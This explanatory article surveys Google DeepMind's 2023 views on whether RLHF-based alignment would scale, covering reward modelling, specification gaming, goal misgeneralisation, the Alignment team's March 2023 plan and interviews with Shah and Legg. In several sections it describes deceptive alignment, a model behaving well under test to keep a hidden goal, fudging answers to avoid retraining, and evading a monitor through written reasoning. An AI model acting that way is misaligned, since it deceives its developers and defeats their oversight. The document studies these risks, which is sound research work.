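# Google DeepMind's public positions in 2023 on whether alignment methods would scale

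## What RLHF does, and who spoke for DeepMind in 2023

Google DeepMind is a London-based artificial intelligence laboratory owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. Its long-standing aim is to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do the range of cognitive tasks people can do. The chatbots of 2023 fell short of that. Companies made them helpful and reasonably safe mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. RLHF is a method of alignment, the effort to get an AI system to pursue what its designers intend. Researchers disagreed about whether RLHF would keep working as systems approached and passed human ability. People at DeepMind discussed this question in research plans, interviews, papers and product reports, though they did not all speak with the same authority.

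### How human feedback trains a model

DeepMind helped invent RLHF. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, a joint project of OpenAI and DeepMind, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game, each a second or two long, and asked which clip was better. About an hour of these judgements was enough to train a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task for which nobody knew how to write a scoring rule. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, co-wrote the paper.

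OpenAI published the recipe for chatbots five years later. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company turned GPT-3, a model that had learned to continue text from the internet, into InstructGPT, which followed requests. First, contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the model learned to imitate them. The model then produced between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and a contractor ranked them, so that one ranking of nine answers yielded 36 pairs. The researchers used these pairs to train a reward model, a separate network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. In the final stage, reinforcement learning, the language model answered new prompts, the reward model scored the answers in place of human raters, and an algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring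 answers more likely.

For each pair of answers, training adjusts the reward model to reduce the loss

−log σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

where x is the prompt, y₁ is the answer the rater preferred, y₂ is the answer the rater rejected, and r is the reward model's score for an answer to that prompt. The function σ is the logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number z into a probability between 0 and 1; log is the natural logarithm. The loss is close to zero when the preferred answer scores far above the rejected one, and it grows when the order is wrong. Only the gap between the two scores matters. That gap is the logarithm of the odds that a rater will prefer the first answer, and Christiano and colleagues compare it to the gap between two chess players' Elo ratings, which predicts how often one will beat the other.

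The reinforcement learning stage then maximises

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π₀ )

Here π is the model in training and π₀ is the same model as it stood after the demonstrations. E is the average over prompts x and over the answers y that π gives to them. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's answers have drifted from the old one's: it is the average, over the new model's answers, of the logarithm of the probability that π gives an answer divided by the probability that π₀ gives it. The number β, which the engineers choose, sets the price of drifting. Ouyang and colleagues included the penalty because a model that pursues the score without restraint will find answers that the reward model overrates. (One version of their objective had a further term that kept the model practised at predicting ordinary text, since RLHF had cost it some of its other skills.)

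The industry took up RLHF because of its results. Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

RLHF could start to go wrong when raters miss errors. Suppose a model gives two answers to a hard question, one correct and plain, the other persuasive but wrong, with a flaw that most raters miss. If 70% of raters prefer the wrong answer, the loss is lowest when σ of the score gap equals 0.7, so the reward model learns to score the wrong answer higher by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The reward model is working as intended because it predicts the raters' preferences correctly, and adding more raters of the same skill would only make its estimate of that gap more precise.

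Reinforcement learning can then magnify the mistake. The model that maximises the objective above multiplies each answer's starting probability by e raised to the power r/β, then rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. If the two answers began equally likely and β is 1, the wrong one ends up ahead 70 to 30, the same split as among the raters. If β is 0.1, the odds in favour of the wrong answer are (7/3)¹⁰, or roughly 4,800 to 1, so the model almost always gives it.

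Raters often disagree. OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time. Researchers can correct for carelessness, and the 2017 project did so by assuming that a rater answers at random one time in ten. Such a correction doesn't help when most raters make the same mistake.

In some methods, a model does some or all of the rating. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) had a model at Anthropic criticise and revise its own answers according to a short list of written principles. A model guided by the same principles then compared answers for harmlessness in place of people, while people still compared answers for helpfulness. They called this use of AI comparisons reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a term that now also covers training in which an AI system supplies all of the preference labels.

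Google researchers tested that fuller version in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024), first released in September 2023. Human judges liked summaries from the two methods equally well, and the AI-labelled model gave harmless replies 88 per cent of the time, against 76 per cent for the human-labelled one. The researchers present RLAIF as a possible answer to the limits on scaling RLHF, but by this they mean the expense of human labels, which they estimate cost more than ten times as much as AI labels. A method can scale in that sense and still fail on work that no available judge, human or machine, can assess. Bai and colleagues wrote that AI supervision of powerful systems might work if the supervisor's ability keeps pace with the supervised system's and the supervisor itself stays aligned. Much of the debate was about whether those conditions would hold.

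### Three reasons for doubt

The simplest worry about RLHF is that people cannot judge work that is beyond them. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) divided the method's difficulties into tractable ones, which better practice could fix, and fundamental ones, which would require something other than RLHF. They counted raters' inability to evaluate hard tasks and models' ability to mislead raters as fundamental. Part of their evidence was an earlier study in which people checking a model's summaries of passages missed more than half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time.

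Summarising a passage is well within human ability, so the study is not direct evidence about superhuman systems, but it does suggest that the trouble begins sooner than one might expect. But RLHF was attractive in the first place because recognising a good result is often easier than producing one. For example, almost anybody can see whether a robot has done a backflip, though almost nobody can do one. The disagreement is largely over how far this advantage extends, and whether AI assistance can extend it. Methods that try to do this are called scalable oversight.

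Specification gaming is a different failure, in which a system scores well on the stated objective in a way its designers did not want. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a DeepMind article co-written by Legg, describes a robot arm that was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face. It flipped the red block over instead. Learning the reward from human judgements removes the crudest loopholes, since a person can see that the blocks are not stacked, but it leaves others. In another of the article's cases, a simulated hand trained on human ratings hovered between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

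Krakovna and colleagues expected the problem to grow as algorithms improved, because a better algorithm finds intricate exploits that a weaker one would miss. They also noted that further feedback can correct an exploit. But somebody has to notice the exploit first, which is less likely the harder the task is.

Even with perfect raters, a system may learn the wrong thing, because several different goals can fit the same training experience. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), also from DeepMind, defines goal misgeneralisation as the case where a system that received correct feedback throughout training keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them towards an unintended goal. In a standard illustration, which *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) repeats, an agent in a video game gets a reward only for collecting a coin. The coin lies near the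 end of the level in training, so the agent learns to go to the end of the level. If the coin is moved elsewhere, the agent runs past it.

Shah and colleagues require only that the system's behaviour be consistent with some goal other than the intended one, and that the system be capable of the intended one. The definition makes no claim about inner desires. They count InstructGPT as an instance because it was meant to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but on some new prompts its behaviour fitted the goal of being informative even when the information was harmful. More varied training can help, and did in one of their simple test environments, but the designers must first think of the situations in which the intended goal and similar goals would lead to different behaviour.

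These failures are more alarming because testing might not expose them. A model could behave well under training or testing in order to pursue other goals later. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) calls this deceptive alignment and illustrates it with a toy calculation. A robot's designers want it to go to corner A, but its own goal is to reach corner B. It will have two training runs, then three runs in use. If it visits B during training, the designers' algorithm permanently changes its goal to A. If the robot goes to B in the first run, it therefore reaches B only once. If it goes to A in both training runs, it keeps its goal and reaches B three times.

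For this to happen, the system must have a goal that persists across individual updates, know something about what its training selects for, and expect the threat of correction to end. The second condition is close to what researchers call situational awareness, a model's knowledge of what it is and of whether it is being trained, tested or used. In 2019 all of this was theoretical, and in the same analysis, whether the conditions are possible is a separate question from whether they are likely.

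### Will AGI use RLHF, and would RLHF make it safe?

Much of the 2023 discussion conflated two questions: whether developers will use RLHF to build AGI, and whether RLHF would make that AGI safe. Even if the answer to the first is yes, the second remains open.

In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), Ngo, Chan and Mindermann assumed, for concreteness, that AGI would come from pretraining one large model and then applying RLHF across a wide range of computer tasks. They argued that the result would probably be dangerous without substantial further effort. Human raters reward a model both for appearing harmless and for getting useful results. When these conflict, a model that can predict what its raters will miss can earn both rewards by hiding what it did. None of the three worked at DeepMind, but the laboratory's own alignment team put forward a similar combination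 of views in its plan of March 2023.

Other combinations of views are coherent too. Someone might expect AGI to need techniques quite unlike RLHF, which would seem to make the method's failings matter less. They would still matter somewhat, since Ngo and colleagues expected much the same analysis to apply to several related ways of training a system on learned rewards. Someone else might think RLHF inadequate alone but still want it as one layer among several, which is roughly the view Casper and colleagues reached. A DeepMind researcher could therefore work on RLHF in 2023 without claiming that it would suffice, or list its flaws without proposing to drop it.

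### The laboratory and its voices

DeepMind was founded in 2010. On 20 April 2023 Google merged it with the Brain team of Google Research, its other main AI research group, to form Google DeepMind, led by DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis. Alba and Love (2023), reporting for Bloomberg, described the merger as Google's latest effort not to fall behind in the AI race, and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote that it would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI". DeepMind's statements from before the merger therefore come from one of Google's two main AI research groups, and later ones come from the combined unit responsible for Gemini, Google's next flagship model.

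Three DeepMind teams did most of the work relevant to whether alignment methods would scale. Rohin Shah's Alignment team ran many small projects on how an AI system might come to act knowingly against its designers' wishes, including work on goal misgeneralisation and mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal workings produce its behaviour. Geoffrey Irving's Scalable Alignment team worked more directly on the problem of fallible raters, studying how to make very capable systems do what people want when people have difficulty telling what that is. One of the ideas it favoured was debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a human judge. Allan Dafoe's Strategy and Governance team worked with other institutions, and with the Alignment team on tests for dangerous capabilities.

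These people did not always speak for DeepMind. Official announcements, technical reports on released models, and commitments to governments are the most authoritative sources for the company's position, but they can be very general. For example, the merger announcement from Google DeepMind (2023) opens with a promise to develop more capable systems "safely and responsibly", which does not commit the company to any particular method.

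Hassabis and Legg had the standing to shape what DeepMind did, but in interviews they gave their own opinions, and a journalist chose what to print. In mid-2023 VentureBeat relayed remarks Hassabis had made to *Wired* about what his staff were building into Gemini, including that there was "no reason to believe that they won't work". The line appears directly after a passage on how little time there may be to develop safeguards. It could be read as confidence in the safeguards or, more naturally, in the model's new abilities, so it would be unwise to base a claim about alignment on it.

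Posts by the research teams carry less authority but are usually more detailed. For instance, the Alignment team's March 2023 plan included a disclaimer that it gave the team's views and that DeepMind had not officially endorsed it. Papers written entirely by DeepMind researchers, such as *Goal Misgeneralization*, have about the same authority, since they show what the researchers thought and were free to publish.

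Papers with outside co-authors are the weakest evidence of a DeepMind position, however strong the research, because people from several institutions had to agree on the text. Affiliations also have to be read as of the publication date. Jan Leike was a DeepMind researcher when he co-authored the 2017 paper on human preferences, but by the time of InstructGPT he was one of the two leads of OpenAI's alignment team, so his 2023 statements about RLHF are evidence of OpenAI's thinking.

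## The alignment team's March 2023 plan

On 7 March 2023 Victoria Krakovna and Rohin Shah, researchers on DeepMind's Alignment team, posted the slides and text of a talk about how the team hoped to make AGI safe. The talk was from a seminar at SERI MATS, a training programme for people entering alignment research. The team expected developers to build AGI with RLHF, and thought that if such a system became dangerous, it would most likely do so during RLHF.

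Krakovna and Shah first titled the post as the team's strategy, but retitled it as some high-level thoughts on the strategy because some readers took it to contain everything the team had thought about an alignment plan. They said they had wanted "partial communication rather than no communication". They also warned that the plan was a work in progress. The post is good evidence of what the team feared and what it was working on, but a gap in it doesn't show that the team had no answer.

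### How the team expected things to go wrong

In *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, a set of slides giving his personal views, Shah divided stories about AI catastrophe into two parts. The "development model" describes how people come to build AGI, and the "risk model" describes how that AGI then leads to catastrophe. He argued that a proposed solution needs a realistic development model, or it may not apply to the systems people build. The team gave its own version of both models in the March post.

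The team thought AGI would probably be a scaled-up foundation model, meaning a very large network trained on broad data such as internet text, then fine-tuned with RLHF. It thought getting there would not need many more fundamental innovations, "though probably still a few". The resulting system would plausibly have situational awareness and be goal-directed, meaning it would behave coherently towards some goal in new situations. The team did not assume that the system would pursue its goal in every situation or be the perfect maximiser described in older writing on the subject.

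The risk model came from *Clarifying AI X-risk*, a November 2022 post by eight authors, including Krakovna and Shah. Krakovna later listed it with the team's other posts on the subject in *DeepMind Alignment Team on Threat Models and Plans* (Vika, 2022; "Vika" is her username). *Clarifying AI X-risk* sorted existing accounts of AI catastrophe by technical cause (specification gaming or goal misgeneralisation) and by the path from that cause to disaster (many interacting systems or one misaligned system that seeks power). In the team's own view, both causes combine to produce a power-seeking system, with goal misgeneralisation contributing slightly more.

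The March post presented this as a sequence of events. During RLHF, a model becomes a "misaligned consequentialist", a system that chooses actions to advance a goal its designers did not intend. It seeks power because power is useful for almost any goal. Tests miss the problem because the model is deceptively aligned, and researchers can't find it by looking inside the model because interpretability is too hard. If society responds badly to early warnings of planning and deception in less capable models, decision-makers may then fail to understand what is happening in time.

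The team thought the danger came from RLHF rather than the earlier training on text, because RLHF tends to make models more goal-directed and because the tasks used in fine-tuning benefit more from planning ahead. Shah explained the first point in a podcast interview from the same month, published in June by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours (Wiblin and Harris 2023, *Rohin Shah on DeepMind*). A model that has only learned to predict text can be thought of as simulating whoever might have written it. It might produce the words of a power-hungry dictator if the text so far suggested one, but only as part of predicting text. Shah thought this an unlikely route to catastrophe because he expected companies to use RLHF to turn such predictors into something more useful, with goals of their own "baked into their weights". He would worry more about the simulated dictator if developers only scaled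 up text prediction and never used RLHF.

Shah thought, however, that the goals might not be in the weights alone. A language model produces a word or part of a word at a time, and each step may involve little planning. But a model can also write out a chain of reasoning, rereading what it has written as it goes, and Shah considered it much more plausible that planning towards a goal would emerge over the whole chain. This scenario worried him most. It matters for the plan because some of the relevant reasoning would then be in text that people can read.

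Krakovna and Shah described the sequence as the most likely way an existential catastrophe would happen, if one did, but said they were uncertain how likely it was in absolute terms.

### Why correct rewards might not be enough

In the Wiblin and Harris interview, Shah cited the argument behind the team's worry about goal misgeneralisation as an example of a conceptual argument strong enough to change someone's mind without an experiment.

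In reinforcement learning, the reward affects the network only through a series of updates. In simplified form, each update is

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + η gₜ

where wₜ stands for the network's weights after t updates, η is the step size, and gₜ is the gradient, the direction of change that the training algorithm calculates from the system's recent attempts and the rewards they earned. Now take two different reward functions that happen to give the same score to every attempt the system makes in training. They yield the same gradient at every step. Starting from the same weights and the same random choices, training therefore ends with exactly the same network, whichever of the two the designers had in mind.

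In the coin game described earlier, a reward for collecting the coin and a reward for reaching the end of the level are such a pair. Shah's more worrying pair was a system that tries to do what people want, and a system with some unrelated goal that knows people will shut it down if it shows signs of deception. Both systems behave well in training and earn high reward, so the reward does not lead the algorithm to change either one.

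The argument does not show that training will produce the deceptive system. Networks may be more likely to learn some goals than others for reasons unrelated to the reward, and the argument does not establish which goals those are. Shah concluded only that, without some further reason, nobody should be confident of getting the aligned system. He said that machine learning researchers often admitted they could find no flaw in this and then went back to what they had been doing. He partly understood this reaction, because clever theoretical arguments in their field have a poor record of predicting experimental results.

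Shah was much less impressed by an older argument, that AI systems would be dangerous because they would not understand what people value. He pointed out that ChatGPT usually interprets requests in a common-sense way and that its failures tend to be failures of skill. He called a system misaligned only when it takes an action that it knows its designers would reject if they knew what it knows. By this definition, a chatbot's false answer may not be evidence of misalignment, because the model may have been unable to tell that the answer was wrong. Shah conceded that there was no easy way to find out whether it could, which made it hard to judge how much progress the field was making.

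### Building aligned models and catching the others

The plan divided the team's work into "components" and "enablers", a scheme Krakovna had set out in June 2022. Components are the elements of an aligned system, and enablers are tools that make the components easier to get right, chiefly by revealing when a model has dangerous properties.

Some of the plan's components aimed to give the model correct feedback. These were scalable oversight, including debate and DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow, and process-based feedback, which rewards the steps of a model's reasoning as well as its answer. In the Wiblin and Harris interview, Shah presented scalable oversight as an extension of RLHF. One remedy for raters' mistakes is to have the language model criticise its own answer and to show the criticism to the rater, who may then notice a fault they missed.

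Wiblin raised the objection that a model trained by fallible people will learn to give them the wrong answers they prefer. Shah replied that in many cases the model could explain to people how they are biased and why they should prefer the better answer, and that training should aim for that explanation. He admitted that in other cases people would keep making the mistake even after hearing the explanation. In those cases, he could imagine a model that was trying to help overall but had learned to fudge a few answers because training would otherwise change it. He would still count that as success, though he did not claim to know that training would produce such a model. That judgment depends on the dishonesty staying limited to a few answers, and Shah gave no mechanism that would limit it.

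Other components were meant to ensure that the model learned the right goal from the feedback. For this, the post listed "mitigating goal misgeneralization" and red-teaming, deliberately searching for inputs that make a model behave badly. One reader, who otherwise thought the plan was pretty good, objected that "mitigating goal misgeneralization" was more a problem statement than a piece of research.

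The objection is fair, because the post gave no method for this item apart from the red-teaming listed next to it, and Shah said in the interview that little work was then under way on red-teaming that would scale to more advanced systems. Developers can use adversarial training, which means training a model on the failures that red-teaming finds. This helps with the coin game, where somebody only has to think of moving the coin, but it helps less with a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test. The plan's answer was therefore less developed for the cause of catastrophe that the team rated slightly more important.

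Krakovna and Shah wrote that they were less confident than OpenAI that the components would work by default, and so relied more on enablers. The team hoped to detect misaligned reasoning through mechanistic interpretability and cross-examination, which checks whether a model's answers are consistent with each other. It would use capability evaluations to identify when a model had become able to do serious harm. The team also wanted to predict sudden changes in what models can do and to detect goal-directedness itself.

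These lines of work were at very different stages. The example for predicting sudden changes was grokking, in which a network that has memorised its training examples abruptly learns the general rule after much further training. Shah was finishing a project on grokking when he spoke to 80,000 Hours. He thought the team now understood it much better, but said the hoped-for benefit to alignment had not fully materialised.

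He did not expect interpretability to fully explain what a large network does either, but he thought partial results could still be useful. For example, if researchers understood a fifth of a model's neurons, they could show raters which of these were most active when the model produced an answer. If a neuron associated with pandemics was active during a question about religion, a rater would know to look more closely.

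### Stopping the process early

Krakovna and Shah pictured training as a path through a space of possible models. Red regions contain highly competent models that would cause a catastrophe, and blue regions contain equally competent ones that would not. In their picture, training ends in a red region by default. The team wanted to find an important point along the path, such as a moment when training rewarded deception, and apply a technique there that would direct the rest of training towards a blue region.

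This is why the authors could write that their techniques "don't have to stand up to misaligned superintelligences". The techniques only had to work while the model was in the grey area between a random network and a misaligned superintelligence. Shah defended the point at some length, because he thought many people online reasoned badly about it. They would imagine how a hostile superintelligence would defeat a proposed technique and conclude that the technique was useless. But developers can apply most techniques from the start of training, when a network's weights are random numbers and nothing in it is working against them. The worst case becomes a good guide to what will happen only once an adversary is looking for it.

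The main question is whether the grey area exists and lasts long enough to be useful. In the Wiblin and Harris interview, Shah said he expected AI systems to become more powerful fairly continuously, even if the pace felt "crazy fast". His best guess was that people who thought his work hopeless expected an abrupt change, in which a system gains a general ability to pursue goals and gather power. On that view, oversight and interpretability make a system look aligned before the change and stop working after it. Shah was not sure he had identified the disagreement correctly, and said the people he had in mind would probably dispute his description.

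Readers of the post also challenged the authors' claim that "the game is skewed in our favour." When a reader asked why, the authors replied that developers can restart training, choose exactly what data the model sees, and use interpretability to examine and change its beliefs and goals. One reader answered that a misaligned model has the advantage of needing to "win" only once.

Someone replying in the thread agreed that this mattered somewhat, but not very much. They argued that, by the same logic, people need to succeed only once, if they build an aligned system powerful enough to end the period of danger. They did not expect anybody to build such a system while human researchers were still doing a meaningful part of the work. They expected many AI systems that could take over together but not individually, so no single escape would decide the outcome. This second point is more useful,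 because an aligned system that nobody is about to build cannot do much to offset the risk from a misaligned one, but if no single system could take over, developers might survive a mistake.

Another reader asked what would keep a model in the blue region once it was there. The reply was that an aligned model would have an incentive to preserve its goals, but would need help extending them correctly to new situations. This incentive gives some protection against deliberate change, but little against the model misunderstanding what its goals imply in unforeseen circumstances.

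These advantages also create a difficulty, because restarting training until a model passes a test selects for models that pass it. Suppose that half of all training runs produce a deceptive model, and that a test catches 90 per cent of these and never rejects an aligned one. If the developer discards each failure and starts again, the model that finally passes has a 0.05/0.55, or about 9 per cent, chance of being deceptive, well below the original 50. Now suppose the developer uses the test as a training signal, and the only effect is that deceptive models learn to pass it 80 per cent of the time. The chance that a passing model is deceptive rises to 0.4/0.9, or about 44 per cent.

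Training against a test could also make some deceptive models honest, and nobody in 2023 knew which effect would be larger. Shah said developers should either train against a measure of alignment or hold it back to decide whether to release the model. He was wary of using such a measure as an alarm while the model is in service. He argued that people worried enough to need the alarm should also worry that the model will work out how to evade it, perhaps by doing its dishonest reasoning in written notes instead of in the part of the network that the alarm monitors.

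A longer exchange was about the list of "general hopes" at the end of the post, which included the grey-area argument and the claim that interpretability is hard but not impossible. A critic said there were a lot of hopes and asked whether they were assumptions of the plan. Shah, speaking only for himself, answered that most were plainly true, such as that people start out in control of the system and can observe how it would behave in situations that have not occurred. The critic agreed with several of these as worded but suspected that they implied stronger claims, such as that the team's methods would detect deception when it mattered.

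Shah conceded that the approach amounted to claiming that a solution in the grey area would be enough. He thought catching early examples of deception made a developer less likely to ever reach the red area, and he asked for counterarguments that did not start by assuming a misaligned superintelligence already existed. The two seem to have agreed on most of the facts but not on how much could be done with them.

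### Eight answers to the case for ruin

The plan also compared its position with that of Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who had published 43 arguments in 2022 for expecting AGI to end in disaster. In August 2022 Krakovna had posted *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*, in which eight unnamed team members rated their agreement with each argument and added comments.

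Several of the items that respondents agreed with most were pessimistic about alignment. Respondents largely accepted that training on even a very exact objective does not produce a system that pursues that objective internally, and that there is no reliable measure of whether an output is aligned. They also largely accepted that corrigibility, a system's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off, runs counter to reasoning towards a goal. Their comments were more qualified. One person strongly agreed that inner alignment is not automatic but thought Yudkowsky's version more false than true, because training on an objective usually does make a system pursue it more. Another agreed about corrigibility but denied that everything tends towards pure pursuit of goals.

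Yudkowsky claims that once a system's abilities begin to generalise far beyond its training, they will generalise further than its alignment does. The survey listed this among the most controversial items. One respondent agreed outright. Another mostly agreed that it would happen by default, but was hopeful because people manage to extend their own values to new situations, so an AGI might too. The related claim that intelligence has a simple core and alignment does not was also controversial. One respondent suggested that "help this agent" looked like a fairly simple core for alignment.

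The respondents also differed over whether anyone could put particular goals into a system or verify that they were there. Some agreed that nobody yet knew how, while two mostly disagreed because they thought interpretability might provide a way. Yudkowsky had also argued that developers would have to train for alignment in safe conditions and rely on it to carry over to dangerous ones. One member of the team asked why they should rely on that when they could train for the desired behaviour directly in the dangerous conditions. The obvious risk is that the system could do real damage during training.

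Members of the team disagreed about scalable oversight seven months before the team published a plan that depended on it. One respondent mostly agreed with the argument about human raters' systematic errors but called it misleading. This person wrote that the hope was for an oversight process smarter than the model, so that the model could not easily exploit any remaining errors. Another thought it unclear whether developers could build enough self-correction into the parts of human feedback that matter most.

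The March post took positions on some of these items. It accepted that correct feedback is not enough, and said that abilities would "possibly" generalise further than alignment. It rejected the claims that corrigibility is unsolvable and that AI developers could not cooperate to slow down. According to the post, this list reflected the plan's perspective and differed a bit from the average respondent's views.

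The eight respondents were only part of the Alignment team, and DeepMind had many other safety researchers, so their answers are weak evidence of views across DeepMind. The post carried a disclaimer to that effect. Some respondents had rated Yudkowsky's original wording and others a summary of one or two sentences. Krakovna sorted the ratings for each item from agree to disagree, so readers cannot trace one person's answers across items to learn, for instance, whether the people who trusted interpretability also expected alignment to generalise. She also reported that respondents often agreed with an argument as stated but doubted that it made disaster much more likely, and that she should have asked for two separate ratings. The high agreement on inner misalignment is therefore weaker evidence of pessimism than it looks. The disagreements are more informative because they show that the team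 had no settled view on whether alignment would generalise.

More than a year later, Krakovna expected the overall pattern to still hold, perhaps with some movement towards disagreement with Yudkowsky, though she had not repeated the survey. One uncertainty raised in the survey was whether AI systems would become useful for alignment research before they became capable of advanced deception. Deception seemed to her to be lagging a little behind at that point, though she said this could change. Language models also seemed to her surprisingly unlike single-minded planners for their level of ability.

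### How likely the team's fears were

In an interview recorded within weeks of the post, Shah said "I don't know" when asked how hard it would be to build systems that do not knowingly defy their designers, and doubted that anybody else had good reason to be confident either way. He could see a case for putting the chance of misalignment going badly anywhere between 1 and 50 per cent, and called the numbers "particularly made up". His answers do not support reading the picture of training that ends by default in a red region as a forecast of doom.

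That range is wide enough to support very different policies at its two ends, but it rules out the confident positions on both sides. The most likely way to reconcile it with the post is to read the red region as explaining what the techniques were for, by describing the world in which they would be needed.

Shah did not expect anyone to produce an alignment technique that was guaranteed to work. He thought experts would disagree about which methods worked best, and that a laboratory might well build a dangerous system with a poor method when a better and cheaper one was available. He therefore expected to have most of his impact by advising an AGI developer, probably DeepMind, on how to align its systems. The plan depended on DeepMind taking that advice, but the company had not endorsed the post, so there was no guarantee that it would.

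### What the team kept and what it changed

In April 2025 Google DeepMind researchers published a much longer paper on their approach to AGI safety. It is a more authoritative guide to the company's thinking than the 2023 slides, since Shane Legg and Allan Dafoe co-wrote it with Krakovna and others. It also covers more than the March 2023 post, which dealt only with misalignment. The paper distinguishes four sources of severe harm: people misusing a system, misalignment, unintentional mistakes by the system, and structural risks, which arise from the interaction of many parties with no single one at fault. It concentrates on technical answers to misuse and misalignment.

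For misalignment, the later approach kept the old components in recognisable form. It still aimed to build an aligned model through better oversight, now called amplified oversight, and more robust training, with interpretability in a supporting role. But it added a second line of defence, using monitoring and restrictions on what a model can access to limit the harm if the model turns out to be misaligned. In 2023 the team had hoped to prevent misalignment in the first place. Because the later approach allows for the possibility that training has failed, its safeguards have to be stronger, as they may have to work against a model that is trying to defeat them.

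The team's other publications shifted in the same direction. By late 2025, Vika had added a short course on AGI safety and a post on evaluating and monitoring for scheming, in which a model pursues hidden goals while deceiving its overseers, to the 2022 collection.

Shah, by then head of AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, gave 80,000 Hours another interview on 4 December 2025, again speaking for himself. He now thought that ordinary alignment techniques would probably prevent catastrophic misalignment. One of his reasons bears on the 2023 risk story. He accepted that flawed feedback could easily teach a model to deceive. But developers would train models on tasks lasting perhaps a week or a month, so the natural prediction was that a model would cheat to get a good score at the end of the task, whereas a plan to take over the world needs a goal with a much longer horizon. He could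 not rule out that deception learned on short tasks would carry over to long ones, so he still considered the catastrophe plausible.

The preference for early intervention remained. In Wiblin's summary of the conversation, Shah expected people to see the problems coming and thought they could already make progress on overseeing superhuman systems and on interpretability. Shah described planning roughly three months to five years ahead, with the option of slowing down or pausing if the team was not ready for what came next. He acknowledged that, however much early practice there was, systems would at some point go from being unable to take over to being able to, and that the techniques would have to keep working through that change, even against a system that had been waiting for it.

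He did not base his optimism on the good behaviour of current models. He had originally become worried because people might be unable to follow a superhuman system's arguments or monitor its reasoning. Current systems did not yet pose those problems, he said, so the success of alignment methods on them was not much evidence of how well the methods would work later.

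## What Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis said in interviews

In its plan, the alignment team assumed that developers would use RLHF and considered what else they would need. Shane Legg, Google DeepMind's chief AGI scientist, said on a podcast on 26 October 2023 that this style of training could help but was "not likely to be a very robust solution". This was the most direct public judgement on the subject by any of the company's leaders that year. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive, gave more interviews in 2023 but talked mainly about testing models and making them better at planning.

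### Why Legg doubted that tuning would be enough

In *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, Dwarkesh Patel asked what it would take to align human-level and superhuman systems, and mentioned RLHF and constitutional AI as the popular methods. Legg briefly listed DeepMind's work, including interpretability, red-teaming and tests for dangerous capabilities, then spent the rest of his answer on what he thought the field needed to do. He started from the view that trying to contain or limit a really capable system would probably fail, so the system had to have good values from the beginning.

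Legg borrowed a distinction from psychology, which he associated with Daniel Kahneman, between fast, automatic thinking (System 1) and slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). A language model that simply produces an answer is using System 1, or "blurting out the first thing". Tuning changes which first reactions are likely. Legg thought this could be very helpful, but the range of things a model might say has an enormous number of dimensions, and tuning only adjusts it at many separate points. He compared tuning to training yourself out of a bad habit, which you can more or less do eventually.

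The sentence before this in the published transcript mentions RLAIF and constitutional AI. The argument also applies to RLHF, because feedback from people and feedback from models both change the probabilities of a model's first answers.

A calculation illustrates Legg's point. If a model chooses among 50,000 pieces of text at each step, there are 50,000¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁷⁰, possible answers that are 100 pieces long. Raters will compare only a tiny fraction of them, so the reward model's scores for the rest are extrapolated from those few.

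That alone doesn't mean the method fails, because neural networks generalise. Correcting one answer also changes many similar ones, which is why a chatbot can respond sensibly to prompts no rater has seen. Legg's argument therefore depends on the empirical claim that this generalisation fails often or badly enough to matter, which he supported with an analogy instead of measurements. The worry is less serious for a chatbot whose makers can find its mistakes and retrain it than for a system that could do great harm with a single mistake.

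### A system that reasons about what it ought to do

Legg's remedy was to have the system think before acting, as a careful person would when facing a hard ethical decision. Suppose a charity asks an AI assistant to raise more money from past donors. A model giving its first reaction might write a letter that exaggerates an emergency, because its training text contains many such letters. Legg's system would go through several steps:

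1. It lists its options, such as an honest appeal, the exaggerated one, or asking the charity for better evidence of need.
2. It uses its model of the world to predict what each option would lead to, including how donors would react if they discovered the exaggeration.
3. It judges each option against the ethical principles its developers want it to follow.
4. It carries out the most ethical option.

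To do this well, the system would need a good model of the world, reliable reasoning, and an understanding of people and ethics. Legg thought developers should train it on lectures, papers and books until it understood ethics at least as well as a very good ethicist. He thought ethicists and society should decide which principles it applied, as this was not a technical problem. He doubted that there was an optimal set, but was fairly sure people could find one that led to much better behaviour than the pessimists feared. People would question the system at length before trusting it, and would keep checking its decisions and reasoning once it was in use.

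Companies were likely to add search and planning to their models anyway, to make them more capable, so using the same abilities for ethical reasoning might take little extra work. Legg thought the language models of 2023 mostly imitated or blended what people had written, and that real creativity would require searching through possibilities. His example was Move 37, a famous move by DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, which at first rated the move as unlikely, then found by searching ahead that it was very good. Legg gave AGI a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2028, and expected a few years of research to solve the remaining problems.

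But planning was also one of the alignment team's fears, because better predictions would help a system with the wrong goal pursue it. One listener raised a similar objection online, writing that much of the optimism about language models came from the impression that they did not pursue outcomes this way and were easy to correct, and that Legg seemed to want to change that.

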